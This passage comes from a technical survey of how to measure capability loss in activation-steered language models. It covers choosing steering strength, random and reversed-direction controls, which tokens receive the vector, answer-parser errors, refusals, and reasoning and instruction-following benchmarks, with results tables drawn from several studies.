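People who deploy a steered model are unlikely to adjust α for every new kind of prompt. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore chose one strength for each method and model, using separate calibration data, and kept it for every later test. They chose the strength with the best target effect, and preferred a stable stretch of the curve to an isolated peak when the scores were close. The final tests then had three gates:

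- **Control.** The model must give the target answer an average probability of at least 0.70, which must be at least 0.15 higher than without steering. There are also requirements for accuracy and stability.
- **Capability.** Average accuracy on four benchmarks, covering reading, general knowledge, science and language understanding, may fall by at most 2 points.
- **Robustness.** When the prompt or the data for building the vector changes, the target probability must stay at 80% or more of its normal value. The changes include translating the question into Chinese and writing it in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

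The full results cover steering four models towards refusal with the difference-in-means method of Panickssery and colleagues and with ITI, which trains a linear classifier to separate two kinds of activation and steers at right angles to the boundary. None of the eight combinations of model and method passed the control gate. In all four models, difference-in-means steering passed the capability gate and ITI failed it. Only difference-in-means steering in Gemma 7B passed the robustness gate.

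Difference-in-means steering and ITI happened to have almost the same effect in three of the models, so comparing their capability results there is close to a matched-effect comparison. This makes the evidence for difference-in-means steering stronger than a pass and a fail suggest. In Llama 2 7B, both methods raised the target probability by 0.12, but average benchmark accuracy rose by 1.5 points with difference-in-means steering and fell by 11.25 points with ITI.

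The robustness result is weaker than it looks. In Gemma, the target probability fell from only 0.58 to 0.48 under Base64, which is 83% of its normal value and passes. In Llama 2 7B, it fell from 0.77 to 0.51, which is 66% and fails. Each question has two options, so both models ended up close to guessing. The ratio also leaves out the unsteered model, which might do no better with Base64.

A single strength can also suit some behaviours and not others. Ding and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B with a method based on principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), using α = 20 for eight behaviours. The probability of the target answer on the hallucination questions fell from 0.59 without steering to 0.36 with it. Reading comprehension fell by about 20 points, averaged over the eight behaviours. Weaker steering might have avoided much of this loss, and they acknowledge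 that a single strength doesn't show the full trade-off.

Matching the effect has the opposite weakness. It shows how much a given change in behaviour degrades the model, but half of the maximum effect may be too little to be useful, and the chosen α* may stop working when the prompts change. A researcher can publish the whole curve, mark the strength intended for use, and test that strength on changed prompts with and without steering.

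### What each comparison can rule out

A sweep shows how large the cost is but not what causes it. Each of these comparisons removes one possible explanation:

| Comparison | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | The model was already this bad at the task | Any push of this size might do the same damage |
| Random direction of equal size | Any push of this size does the same damage | The new behaviour might lower the score, however the researcher produces it |
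| Reversed direction | The change in behaviour is a by-product of general damage | A push along this line might harm the task in either direction |
| Prompt with the same effect | The new behaviour alone explains the loss | Which part of the intervention causes the extra loss |

The unsteered run should go through the same code with α set to zero. If its answers differ from those of the ordinary model, the code is changing something besides the activations.

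### Random directions

One random direction may happen to be unusually harmful or harmless, so a researcher needs several. If the steering vector were no different from another random draw, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of harming the model more than all of 20 random directions.

For each of 109 steering settings, Raj compared the steering vector with 20 random vectors of the same length. The steering vectors moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while the random ones had almost no average effect. But he ran these controls only on the target behaviours. Testing whether a capability loss is specific to a steering vector requires running the random vectors on the capability tasks too. Bhandari and Wade report no random-vector control, so the losses they measured could include damage that any vector of the same length would cause.

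Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), which steered Qwen3 14B against sycophancy, therefore scaled each direction until it produced about the same KL divergence, 0.09 to 0.11, on unrelated prompts. Random directions had on average 26.5% of the real vector's effect, so a good part of the apparent success might come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

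Raj also matched random directions by KL divergence and found almost no average effect. The results may differ because he averaged over steering towards and away from each behaviour. A disturbance that always favours the same answer helps steering in one direction and hurts it in the other, so the effects cancel out in the average. Luo and colleagues measured a single behaviour at a single layer, so their percentage may not apply elsewhere.

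Matching by KL divergence is better suited to studying the target effect than to measuring damage. Divergence on unrelated prompts is a sign of unwanted change, so equalising it can remove part of the difference in damage that the researcher wants to measure. Matching the vectors by length is a better starting point for measuring lost capability.

Another control uses the same examples as the real vector but swaps the two labels at random within each pair. This keeps the topics and style of the examples and is meant to remove the behaviour, but the swaps don't always cancel out. Luo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between these shuffled vectors and the real one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity was above 0.5 for a quarter of the shuffled vectors. Only four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had a similarity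 above 0.8. A shuffled vector that closely resembles the real one is a poor control, so researchers who use this method should report the similarities.

Ablation needs a different control. In a space of d dimensions, the component of a vector along a random direction is typically about 1/√d of its length. In Llama 3.1 8B, where d is 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.15 for a vector of length 9.4. The component along a direction the model uses may be many times larger, so ablating a random direction is a much smaller change and will usually look harmless. A fairer control is to measure how much the real ablation removes from each token's vector and subtract a random vector of that length.

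### Reversed directions and mirrored prompts

If steering towards a behaviour increases it, steering the opposite way should reduce it. In Luo and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, the real vector raised the score by 4.23 and its exact reverse lowered it by 3.90. The effect of general damage on the score would not normally change sign when the vector is reversed.

Raj found a case that fails this check. An LLM judge scored hallucination in free-form replies from 0 to 4. The unsteered models averaged 1.86, and steering raised the score to about 2.08 whether it was towards hallucination or away from it. A researcher who had only steered towards hallucination might have reported a success, but a general loss of accuracy would explain the higher score just as well.

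Reversing the steering direction also works as a check on capability scores. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports that steering slightly improved some side-effect measures, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains. The gains therefore seem to depend on the direction and not just on a small disturbance to the model. Reversal can't be used to check ablation, because r and −r define the same line and removing the component along either gives the same result.

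Reversing the prompt can expose a different problem. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who was wrong and one with a user who was right. They steered two models against sycophancy and scored each model in two ways. All four scores improved when the user was wrong, but three got worse when the user was right. This suggests that steering had partly taught the models to disagree with users, which would have looked like honesty if every user in the test had been wrong.

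### Prompting for the same effect

Some behaviours lower a score no matter how the researcher produces them. For example, longer solutions can reach the token limit. The researcher can measure how much of the loss comes from the behaviour itself by using a written instruction, instead of steering or ablation, to produce the same target effect.

Comparisons between prompting and steering also have to match the size of the effect on behaviour. The prompts in *Mind the Performance Gap* changed behaviour less than steering did, so their better accuracy doesn't show which method would lower accuracy less for the same change in behaviour. A researcher can write a series of instructions, from a mild request to an insistent one, and plot their results alongside those for different steering strengths.

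In the invented example, steering at α = 5 produced replies of 240 tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.04. Suppose 20 random directions of the same length lower accuracy by 0.005 on average and never by more than 0.015, while an instruction to explain each step more fully also produces 240-token replies and lowers accuracy by 0.03. The results for the random directions make it unlikely that just any vector of this length would lower accuracy as much as steering did. The result for the instruction suggests that about three quarters of the loss comes with longer replies, so the researcher should count unfinished solutions and repeat the test with a higher token limit. The other 0.01 might be an effect of steering itself, but in a test of 200 problems it amounts to only two answers.

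## Making sure the test receives the intervention

Comparing a steered model with an unsteered one, or with random directions, is informative only if the intervention can affect the score. If the test steers only one token per question, the intervention may barely affect the score, which then stays level at every strength, as it would if the intervention were harmless. The opposite error is also common, where the score falls even though the model's answers are still right, because the marking program can't parse them.

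### One push or two hundred

Researchers score a benchmark in one of two ways. In single-pass scoring, the model processes a multiple-choice question once, and the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters as the next token. In generated scoring, the model writes out an answer, often with its reasoning steps, and a program extracts the final letter or number.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses single-pass scoring on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each prompt offers the best correct answer and the best incorrect answer as A and B, in random order, and the higher-scoring letter counts as the model's choice. This method takes little compute and doesn't need an LLM judge or a program to extract the answer from generated text.

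But single-pass scoring can leave an intervention almost nothing to act on. Suppose a question takes up 120 tokens, and a written solution to it takes up another 200. The number of tokens that receive the steering vector depends on where the researcher adds it:

| Tokens steered | Single-pass scoring | Written solution |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt, once | 1 | 1 |
| Newest token at each step | 1 | 200 |
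| Tokens of the reply only | 0 | 199 |
| All tokens | 120 | 319 |

The third row starts at zero because the model predicts the first token of its reply from the last token of the prompt. If that first token is the answer letter, the model produces it before there are any reply tokens to steer. The written solution gets 199 pushes instead of 200 because the model doesn't process the solution's final token.

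"Last-token steering" can refer to either of the first two rows. Heyman and Vandeputte mention methods that intervene only on the last token of the prompt, whereas *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a baseline that steers each new token as the model writes. If a paper specifies only "last token", readers can't tell whether the model was steered once or hundreds of times for a long solution.

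The effects of steering also accumulate as a model writes out a solution. Models normally store part of their computation for earlier tokens, so each new token depends on computation that the researcher has already steered. If the code turns this storage off, recomputes the whole text at every step and applies steering only to the newest token, each step has just one steered token. Even then, an error in one line of the solution can lead to another in the next.

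A single study can steer one token position in one test and many in another. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) adds vectors in a chosen set of layers, at the last token position of every generation step. It measures the target behaviour by scoring "Yes" and "No" right after the words "My answer:", so steering at only one position affects the result. It also has the model explain its choice, which means steering at every new token. A strength that looks safe for the one-word answer may be far too high for the explanation.

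Adding a steering vector at only the last token may well change which letter the model picks if the vector was built from answer letters. But this leaves the activations for the rest of the question unchanged, so the model can still use them in later layers.

### How Bhandari and Wade found a blind test

Bhandari and Wade had planned to use single-pass MMLU as their main capability test. They steered only the newest token at each step, which meant one token per MMLU question. Accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength they tried.

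To check whether this meant steering was harmless, they ran a positive control, a test that should produce a visible change. When they steered every position instead of only the last, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36, as mentioned in the first section. Guessing among four options gives 0.25, so the model lost 0.44 of its 0.55 advantage over guessing. This showed that the benchmark could detect damage when enough tokens received the vector.

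The control shows that a flat MMLU score was poor evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that steering only the newest token does any harm. The paper doesn't say which model or strength the control used, so we can't compare the size of the drop with the paper's other results.

They therefore made written GSM8K solutions their main test and recorded the change as a departure from their registered plan. Sentiment steering did reduce performance on this test, by the 0.02 to 0.05 reported in the previous section.

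It is better to keep the intervention as it is and choose a test whose results it can affect. Keeping MMLU and steering every position instead would have tested a different intervention from the one being studied, and might have caused damage that users of the steered model would never encounter.

Multiple-choice tests can be sensitive to steering. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, an honesty method that steered all tokens lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by 16 points, while scores on two tests of written replies fell less.

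The number of steered tokens may also help explain why Raj found larger losses on word problems than on the multiple-choice benchmarks used to choose the steering strength. His steering begins where the model starts to answer, so it affects few tokens if the answer is a single letter. But word problems also require more steps of reasoning, and his results don't separate the two explanations. Having the model write out its working before each multiple-choice answer would help separate them.

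### Normal exam scores and incoherent replies

Izawa and colleagues found a much more striking mismatch. They steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (a defeatist character). They built each vector from 20 questions and five pairs of contrasting instructions, and added it to the residual stream at every token of the reply.

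They tested the result by pairing each of 20 new questions with the same ten instructions, giving 200 replies per setting, and repeated this five times. They used the persona-vectors judge described earlier to score the replies for the persona and for coherence. The judge is instructed to ignore whether an answer is correct or logical, so a low coherence score mainly indicates rambling or confusion.

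Three people compared pairs of replies and agreed with the judge's coherence scores 91.7% of the time. In each pair, one reply had scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. This is evidence that the judge can detect a collapse in coherence, but it doesn't test whether the judge can detect a small decline.

Strengthening a persona made coherence collapse sooner and more steeply than suppressing it did. In one example, Qwen had instructions to be humorous and was also steered towards humour while explaining how to recycle household items. The judge's scores for the replies were:

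| Steering strength α | Coherence score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 0.3 |

At the highest strength, much of the reply was the word "like", over and over.

MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths where coherence had already collapsed. A researcher relying on MMLU could therefore have approved a model that was unable to explain recycling.

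Perplexity, which Izawa and colleagues measured by having the unsteered model score the steered replies, did little better. In Qwen, it rose by similar amounts in both steering directions, although coherence fell much faster in one of them. In Llama, it rose markedly when they strengthened a persona, so there it roughly followed the loss of coherence.

Scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test, declined modestly, and only after coherence had collapsed at lower values of the steering strength α. A researcher who raised α until IFEval scores dropped would therefore stop too late.

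### Does token position explain the stable MMLU score?

Izawa and colleagues steered only the tokens of the reply and generated one answer to each MMLU question. If that answer was just a letter, the steering had little or no chance to affect it, while in a long reply to an open question the steering was applied at every token. They don't report how long the MMLU answers were, so this possible explanation is an inference and not one of their findings.

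Some of their results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Steering towards hallucination did affect MMLU, so at least that vector reached the answers. IFEval requires written replies, which should be steered at many tokens, yet its score also fell late. On an ICML slide, Izawa and colleagues also show GSM8K, a set of word problems whose solutions usually run to many tokens. The slide's heading is that general utility metrics don't predict the pattern of coherence loss.

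Decoding is another possible explanation. They sampled the replies for the coherence test but used greedy decoding for MMLU and IFEval. When a steered model samples an unlikely token, the rest of the reply builds on it and can become incoherent, so greedy decoding might keep a reply coherent at a higher steering strength.

An experiment could test the token explanation directly by running the same MMLU questions at the same α in three ways: with a letter as the whole answer, with a written explanation before the letter, and with a letter alone but every token of the question steered too. If accuracy fell only in the second and third versions, the number of steered tokens would probably explain the stable score. If accuracy stayed level in all three, steering that ruins open-ended replies would seem to leave the knowledge tested by MMLU intact. Repeating the coherence test with greedy decoding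 would show how much sampling contributes to the incoherence.

### Correct answers marked as wrong

Scoring generated text lets the intervention act on more tokens, but it requires a parser, a program that finds the final answer in the text. Parsers usually match patterns, such as a number after the words "the answer is". If steering changes how the model presents its answers, the parser may miss correct ones.

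Bhandari and Wade found that their GSM8K parser missed some solutions that ended with a bare number. They added a rule to accept such a number when the other rules had found nothing, then applied it to the stored solutions from all 45 sentiment runs. The new rule changed 1,644 marks, all from wrong to right. One Llama run that had seemed to lose too much accuracy to be usable turned out to be normal.

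If each run covered about six strengths with 200 problems at each, those corrections affected roughly 3% of the solutions, which is about as large as the loss the researchers were trying to measure. Subtracting one score from the other would mostly cancel an error that affected steered and unsteered solutions equally. But steering often changes style, so researchers can't assume that the error affects both equally.

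The evidence that the new rule was right is that they reviewed every changed item, with the text and the correct answer side by side, and approved them all. Every correction changed a wrong mark to a right one, but this isn't evidence for the rule, because a rule that applies only when the parser has found no answer can never turn a right mark into a wrong one.

The way a model presents its answers can affect its score even without steering. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern matching failed to find an answer in 21.8% of MMLU responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but only 2.6% of those from an 8-billion-parameter one. On the harder MMLU Pro, the figures were 47.4% and 16.1%. Comparing the two models' scores would partly measure how easily pattern matching could find their answers, and the same could happen when comparing steered and unsteered versions of one model.

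According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), pattern matching can miss answers in bold, italics or a box. On MMLU, it ranked Google's Gemma 3 27B above Qwen3 32B, while human markers and an LLM judge both ranked Qwen higher. The paper argues that small formatting differences should affect scores only in tests of instruction following.

A model successfully steered to answer in another language could also appear to have become worse at arithmetic because the parser misreads its answers. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a parser for multilingual word problems that treats every full stop in a number as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. German uses a full stop to separate thousands, so the parser would read "1.000", meaning one thousand, as 1. The parser also returns nothing if the solution lacks a fixed phrase before the answer.

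A language model can also act as the parser. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses a Qwen3 model to extract the answer, but not to decide whether it is right. When people checked these extractions, the agreement score was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The study uses the human-checked examples to correct for the parser's mistakes. In simplified form, if the parser gives an accuracy of 0.80 on a checked sample and people give 0.83, the researcher adds 0.03 to the parser's result for the full set. A steering study should calculate this correction separately for steered and unsteered replies, because the parser may make different mistakes on each.

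### Cut-off replies and refusals

Token limits matter most when steering makes replies longer. Bhandari and Wade capped GSM8K solutions at 512 tokens, a quarter of the limit in their length tests. In one run, steering a compressed version of Mistral towards longer replies raised the median length to 643 tokens. If its GSM8K solutions had reached the same median, more than half would have hit the limit before giving an answer.

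Refusals should be counted separately from wrong answers, since a model that declines a word problem may still be able to solve it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* measures refusals by giving the model harmless requests and having an LLM judge count how many the model declines. Counting refusals on the benchmark questions would show how much of a drop in accuracy comes from them.

Single-pass scoring has the opposite problem, because it can hide refusals. Suppose steering makes the model assign a probability of 0.90 to "Sorry" as its next token, 0.06 to the correct letter A, and less to each of the other letters. A researcher who compares only the letters will mark the question as correct, but a user would usually get a refusal.

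### What to do with unreadable replies

Studies treat replies without a readable answer in different ways. Bhandari and Wade count them as wrong. When the parser in *ABCD* (2026) finds no answer, it picks one at random, which will be right about a tenth of the time on a question with ten options. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves unreadable replies out of the accuracy calculation.

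Leaving out unreadable replies can hide the damage a steering study is meant to measure. Suppose an unsteered model answers 90 of 100 problems correctly. Under steering it gets 63 right and 7 wrong, and the other 30 replies are unreadable. If those 30 are left out, accuracy is 63 out of 70, or 90%, and steering seems to do no damage. If they count as wrong, accuracy is 63%.

To interpret either figure, we need to know what the 30 replies contain. If 25 give the right answer in an unusual format, the true accuracy is 88% and most of the apparent loss comes from the parser. If all 30 are loops of repeated words, 63% is the better estimate of how often a user will get a correct answer.

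*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* reports a manual check of 500 responses, which found that the parser had failed on 1.3%. Of the responses it failed on, 47% contained contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% had faults such as endless repetition. Steering could cause any of these problems, so a researcher should count them for both the steered and the unsteered model.

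### A procedure for checking the test

1. **Log how many tokens receive the intervention.** The code that changes the activations can add one to a counter each time it does so. For every question, record the total and how many of the changes came before the model gave its answer. Compare this with the expected number, such as 1 for single-pass scoring with last-token steering. Check batches of questions with particular care. Software often pads short prompts with empty tokens so that all the prompts in a batch have the same length. If the padding comes at the end, the code may steer an empty token that has no effect on the answer.

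2. **Run a positive control.** Choose a strength at which open-ended replies are plainly broken, and run the benchmark at that strength without changing anything else. If the score falls, the test can detect at least severe damage. A few strengths between this one and the intended one will show whether it also detects milder damage. If the score stays level, steer every position as well. A fall at that point suggests that the original test steered too few tokens. If the score still doesn't move, the code may not be applying the vector during the benchmark at all.

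3. **Read a sample of failures.** Take perhaps 50 zero-scoring replies from the steered model and 50 from the unsteered one, and mix them so that the reader doesn't know which is which. Sort them into wrong answers, correct answers that the parser missed, cut-off replies, refusals, and empty or looping text. Read some replies marked as correct too, because a parser can pick up the right number by accident from the middle of a wrong solution.

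4. **Rescore the stored outputs.** Save the full text of every reply and whether it ended normally or hit the token limit. After fixing the parser, apply the new version to all the replies, steered and unsteered, and review every mark that changes. This requires no new replies from the model. Cut-off replies are the exception, since the missing text doesn't exist, so run those questions again with a higher limit for both models.

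## Testing reasoning and instruction following

Reasoning is a likely place to find hidden damage, because a solution can be wrong even when every sentence in it reads well. Suppose a steered model answers the ticket question with "Three children at £6 each pay £16. With the adults' £24, the total is £40." The English is fine and the second sum follows from the first, but three sixes are 18, so the answer is wrong.

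### How small losses multiply

Suppose a problem takes eight steps, the unsteered model gets each step right 98% of the time, and any wrong step spoils the answer. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of a correct solution is

0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

If steering lowers the accuracy of each step from 98% to 95%, the chance of getting all eight steps right falls from 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85 to 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. A drop of 3 points per step becomes a drop of 19 points per solution. Someone reading single steps could easily overlook the change, because errors rise only from two in a hundred to five.

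The size of the loss depends on the number of steps:

| Steps | Correct solutions at 98% per step | Correct solutions at 95% per step | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 3 |
| 8 | 85% | 66% | 19 |
| 30 | 55% | 21% | 33 |
| 100 | 13% | 1% | 13 |

The loss shrinks again for very long problems because the unsteered model fails most of them too.

Real solutions don't follow this formula exactly. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested unsteered models on arithmetic procedures of different lengths and checked the intermediate steps. In seven of the ten models that usually showed their steps, 12% to 20% of the examples had a wrong step but a correct final answer. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but as the procedures grew longer, mistakes such as skipping a step or using the wrong number rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors.

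Errors can also cluster in certain problems. If the model gets every step wrong in one problem out of 20 and every step right in the others, its accuracy is 95% both per step and per solution. The formula helps explain why a small loss might matter, but the researcher has to measure the loss on complete solutions.

### What each kind of test isolates

**Exact-answer mathematics** tests whether multi-step reasoning reaches the right result. A program compares the final answer with the correct one, so the style of the prose doesn't affect the score, but the format of the answer does. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026), a prompt that asked for step-by-step work and a final number on its own line raised an unsteered Mistral 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K from about 0.20 to 0.64. The study attributes the gain to the readable final answer,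 though the request to work step by step may have helped too.

Mathematics is also easy to disrupt. In the same study, steering lowered the mathematics score from 0.64 to between 0.36 and 0.38 at moderate strengths, and to 0.07 or less at the highest strengths. Strong steering in random directions also disrupted mathematics, but changed the scores for other behaviours by at most 0.12. A random-direction control is therefore more important for a mathematics test than for most other tests.

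**Code with unit tests** checks whether the model can write correct programs. A unit test runs the model's program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A function meant to find the median of a list might work for five numbers but fail for six because it doesn't average the middle two, and most readers wouldn't notice the error. An evaluation should count programs that don't run at all separately from those that run but give a wrong result, since a program may fail to run only because of a misplaced bracket.

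**Multi-step questions** test whether the model can combine facts. Answering "What is the currency of the country that contains the Taj Mahal?" requires the facts that the Taj Mahal is in India and that India uses the rupee. The researcher should also ask for each fact separately. If the steered model gets both right but misses the combined question, the problem is probably in connecting them. If it can no longer locate the Taj Mahal, the loss is in factual knowledge.

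Some tests spread the steps over a conversation. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steered models could decide when to call a software tool, when to ask the user for missing details, and when to do neither. If the right decision was to wait, the user then supplied the missing detail or tool, and the model had to make the call. With one steering method, Qwen3 8B made the right first decision 42% of the time, slightly more often than with a written instruction (40.5%). But it followed through successfully in only 16.25% of cases, compared with 24.5% for the instruction. Both follow-through rates were above the unsteered model's 13%, so steering did not reduce this ability. However, a test that stopped at the first decision would have ranked steering above the instruction.

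**Checkable instructions**, as in IFEval, test whether a reply meets requirements that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The strictest common score counts a prompt as passed only if the reply meets every requirement in it. The program checks only the form of the reply, so a paragraph of nonsense can pass a ban on commas. In their own test of instruction following, Cai and colleagues therefore used a program to check each reply's form, then an LLM judge to check that the reply was coherent and answered the question.

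A target behaviour can conflict with an instruction. For example, a model steered to write long replies will break more word limits. Reporting the results for each type of instruction shows whether the model also fails to follow instructions unrelated to length.

**Judged relevance** covers requests that no program can check. A judge rates how well the reply addresses the request. This catches a model steered to be a vegan campaigner that responds to a question about bicycle brakes by talking about dairy farming. The rating doesn't measure whether advice about the brakes is correct. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* scores relevance and IFEval separately, which makes sense because a reply can be on topic and break every formatting rule, or follow every rule and be off topic.

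### Choosing questions that can reveal a loss

Cai and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B solved none of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, with or without steering. Its score couldn't fall, so the result says nothing about whether steering did any harm. Tests that are too easy cause a similar problem. Suppose steering halves the odds of a correct answer, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

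| Unsteered accuracy | Steered accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | 2 |
| 80% | 67% | 13 |
| 50% | 33% | 17 |
| 20% | 11% | 9 |
| 2% | 1% | 1 |

The effect on the odds is the same in every row, but it would be easy to miss in the first and last. The best questions are ones the unsteered model gets right some of the time, so the right test depends on the model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Cai and colleagues measured unsteered accuracy of 50.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 80.6% for Qwen3 8B. Both scores leave room to detect a loss, but testing a much stronger model would require harder problems.

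If the model samples its replies, the researcher can run it eight times on each candidate question and keep the questions it gets right two to seven times. With greedy decoding, repeated runs normally give the same answer, so it is better to choose a difficulty level at which the model scores perhaps 40% to 80% overall. The researcher can make problems harder by adding steps.

The unsteered model then has to answer the chosen questions again. Suppose it has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, and the researcher keeps only the questions it got right on the first attempt. It scored 100% on those questions the first time, but would score about 70% on a second attempt. Comparing the steered model with the first attempt would therefore show a loss of about 30 points even if α were zero.

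A few easy questions are still worth including. They rarely reveal a mild loss, but if the model starts to fail them when steered, steering has severely damaged its performance.

### A large loss that readers would notice

*Mind the Performance Gap* tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire that turns a written request, such as to be funny, into changes to a model's internal features. The study covered 14 behaviours and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models had to explain their reasoning before choosing an answer. They answered each question under four conditions: with no request for the behaviour, with the request in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both. GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of the explanations from 1 to 5.

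| Condition | Llama 8B accuracy | Llama 8B coherence | Llama 70B accuracy | Llama 70B coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, no request | 64.1% | 4.6 | 85.5% | 4.9 |
| Request in the prompt | 66.2% | 4.6 | 86.9% | 4.9 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.2 | 73.4% | 3.9 |
| Both | 52.9% | 2.5 | 79.0% | 4.4 |

The drops in the first section, from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, compare steering with prompting. Compared with the unsteered model, steering lowered the smaller model's score by 17.8 points and the larger model's by 12.1. These drops are still large, and the smaller model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

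Coherence fell as well, so the damage was not hidden. On the study's scale, a score of 2 means the reader can make out some relevant ideas, but the overall purpose may be unclear. The study also counted some replies as wrong because they lacked the tag that marked the final answer. These replies were mostly incoherent, so part of the loss comes from replies that never gave a usable answer.

The effect on accuracy varied widely between behaviours. Steering the smaller model to be concise or diplomatic left accuracy at 60.8%. Steering it to be humorous lowered accuracy to 32.2%, and steering it to be educational lowered it to 24.7%, about the same as guessing. An educational tone sounds well suited to exam questions, so a behaviour's name is a poor guide to how steering will affect accuracy.

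Across individual replies, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.30 for the smaller model and 0.31 for the larger one. Replies with a coherence score near 1 were right 30% to 35% of the time, and those with a score of 5 were right 70% to 90% of the time. This supports the study's conclusion that incoherence directly predicts a loss of reasoning, but only on average. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation, so a coherent explanation is weak evidence that a particular answer is right. Question difficulty may also explain some of the correlation, since easy questions make both a clear explanation and a correct answer more likely.

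### Replies that leave the question behind

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found a similar pattern in open-ended replies. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, punctuation habits and imitations of public figures. GPT-4.1 rated the replies for relevance and coherence from 0 to 100. Mean relevance was 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 for two models given written instructions to show the behaviour. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with instructions.

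These differences don't measure lost capability, because they compare the steered model with prompted models rather than with its unsteered version. One of the two prompted models was a GPT-4 model, which is much more capable. The relevance judge penalised invented facts as well as digressions, so its score doesn't measure only whether the model stayed on topic.

The averages may also overstate the loss of relevance and coherence that a careful user would see. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20, and both measures fell steadily towards zero as strength increased. The steered behaviour usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then weakened, so nobody would choose the strongest settings, but the averages may include them.

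A smaller study suggests that the effect of steering depends on model size. *Persona Matters* (2026) steered models towards character traits while they wrote short answers, which GPT-5.2 scored from 0 to 1. The average change in score, up or down, was 0.172 for Qwen3 4B and 0.021 for Qwen3 32B. The larger model may be more robust, but the steering may also have changed its character less. In the 4B model, even steering towards "serious" and "factual" made the answers worse.

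### Costs that depend on the method and the trait

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* gives the clearest evidence that a steered model can lose capability while staying largely coherent. The researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B to hide its own failures or to be dismissive of people in distress, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. They compared three methods. Uniform steering adds the same vector to the activations at every token. The other two change only activations on the wrong side of a boundary. One moves them all to a fixed target, and the other moves each across the boundary by an amount that depends on how far away it started.

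The researchers ran MMLU at the settings they had chosen for each method. An LLM judge rated honesty or compassion, and separately coherence, from 0 to 100:

| Steering | Honesty or compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty: none, with an honest prompt | 93 | 95 | 82.2 |
| Honesty: uniform | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
| Honesty: fixed target | 77 | 87 | 65.8 |
| Honesty: mirrored | 62 | 89 | 78.9 |
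| Compassion: none, with a compassionate prompt | 81 | 94 | 82.2 |
| Compassion: uniform | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Compassion: fixed target | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Compassion: mirrored | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

The 16-point MMLU loss mentioned in the first section came from steering towards honesty with the fixed-target method. Steering towards compassion with the same method lowered MMLU by only 4 points. The coherence scores were much closer, at 87 for honesty and 91 for compassion. The loss also depended on the model. In Qwen3.6 27B, steering towards honesty with the same method changed MMLU by no more than about 0.6 points.

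Coherence is high partly because of how the researchers chose the settings. They looked for the strongest effect on the trait among settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence, so the table could not include a setting that produced gibberish. Many people would choose a setting the same way in practice, but this method still selected one that caused a 16-point loss.

The mirrored method reduced performance the least, but it also had the smallest effect on honesty, 62 compared with 75 and 77 for the other two. Some of its advantage may therefore come from weaker steering.

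A third experiment, on toxicity, makes weaker steering a less convincing explanation. The instructions told the model to be abusive, and the three methods restored similar levels of civility, with scores of 79 to 85. The researchers measured capability with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the steered and unsteered models' replies to ordinary requests, so a win rate of 0.5 means no loss. The two selective methods stayed between 0.44 and 0.53 at every strength. Uniform steering fell to 0.37 at α = 1 and 0.06 at α = 3, the strength used to restore civility. Its coherence at α = 3 was 90.5, compared with 93.5 for the unsteered model with a civil prompt.

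The researchers measured coherence while steering layer 26 and the win rate while steering layer 29, and they used different prompts. The steered replies that the judge almost always rejected may therefore have been less coherent than the score of 90.5 suggests, so the low win rate doesn't prove that the coherence score misses problems that the judge detected.

They also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations that a judge scores from 1 to 10. Scores stayed close to normal with mirrored steering but fell with fixed-target honesty steering and with strong uniform steering.

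### Steering how a model reasons

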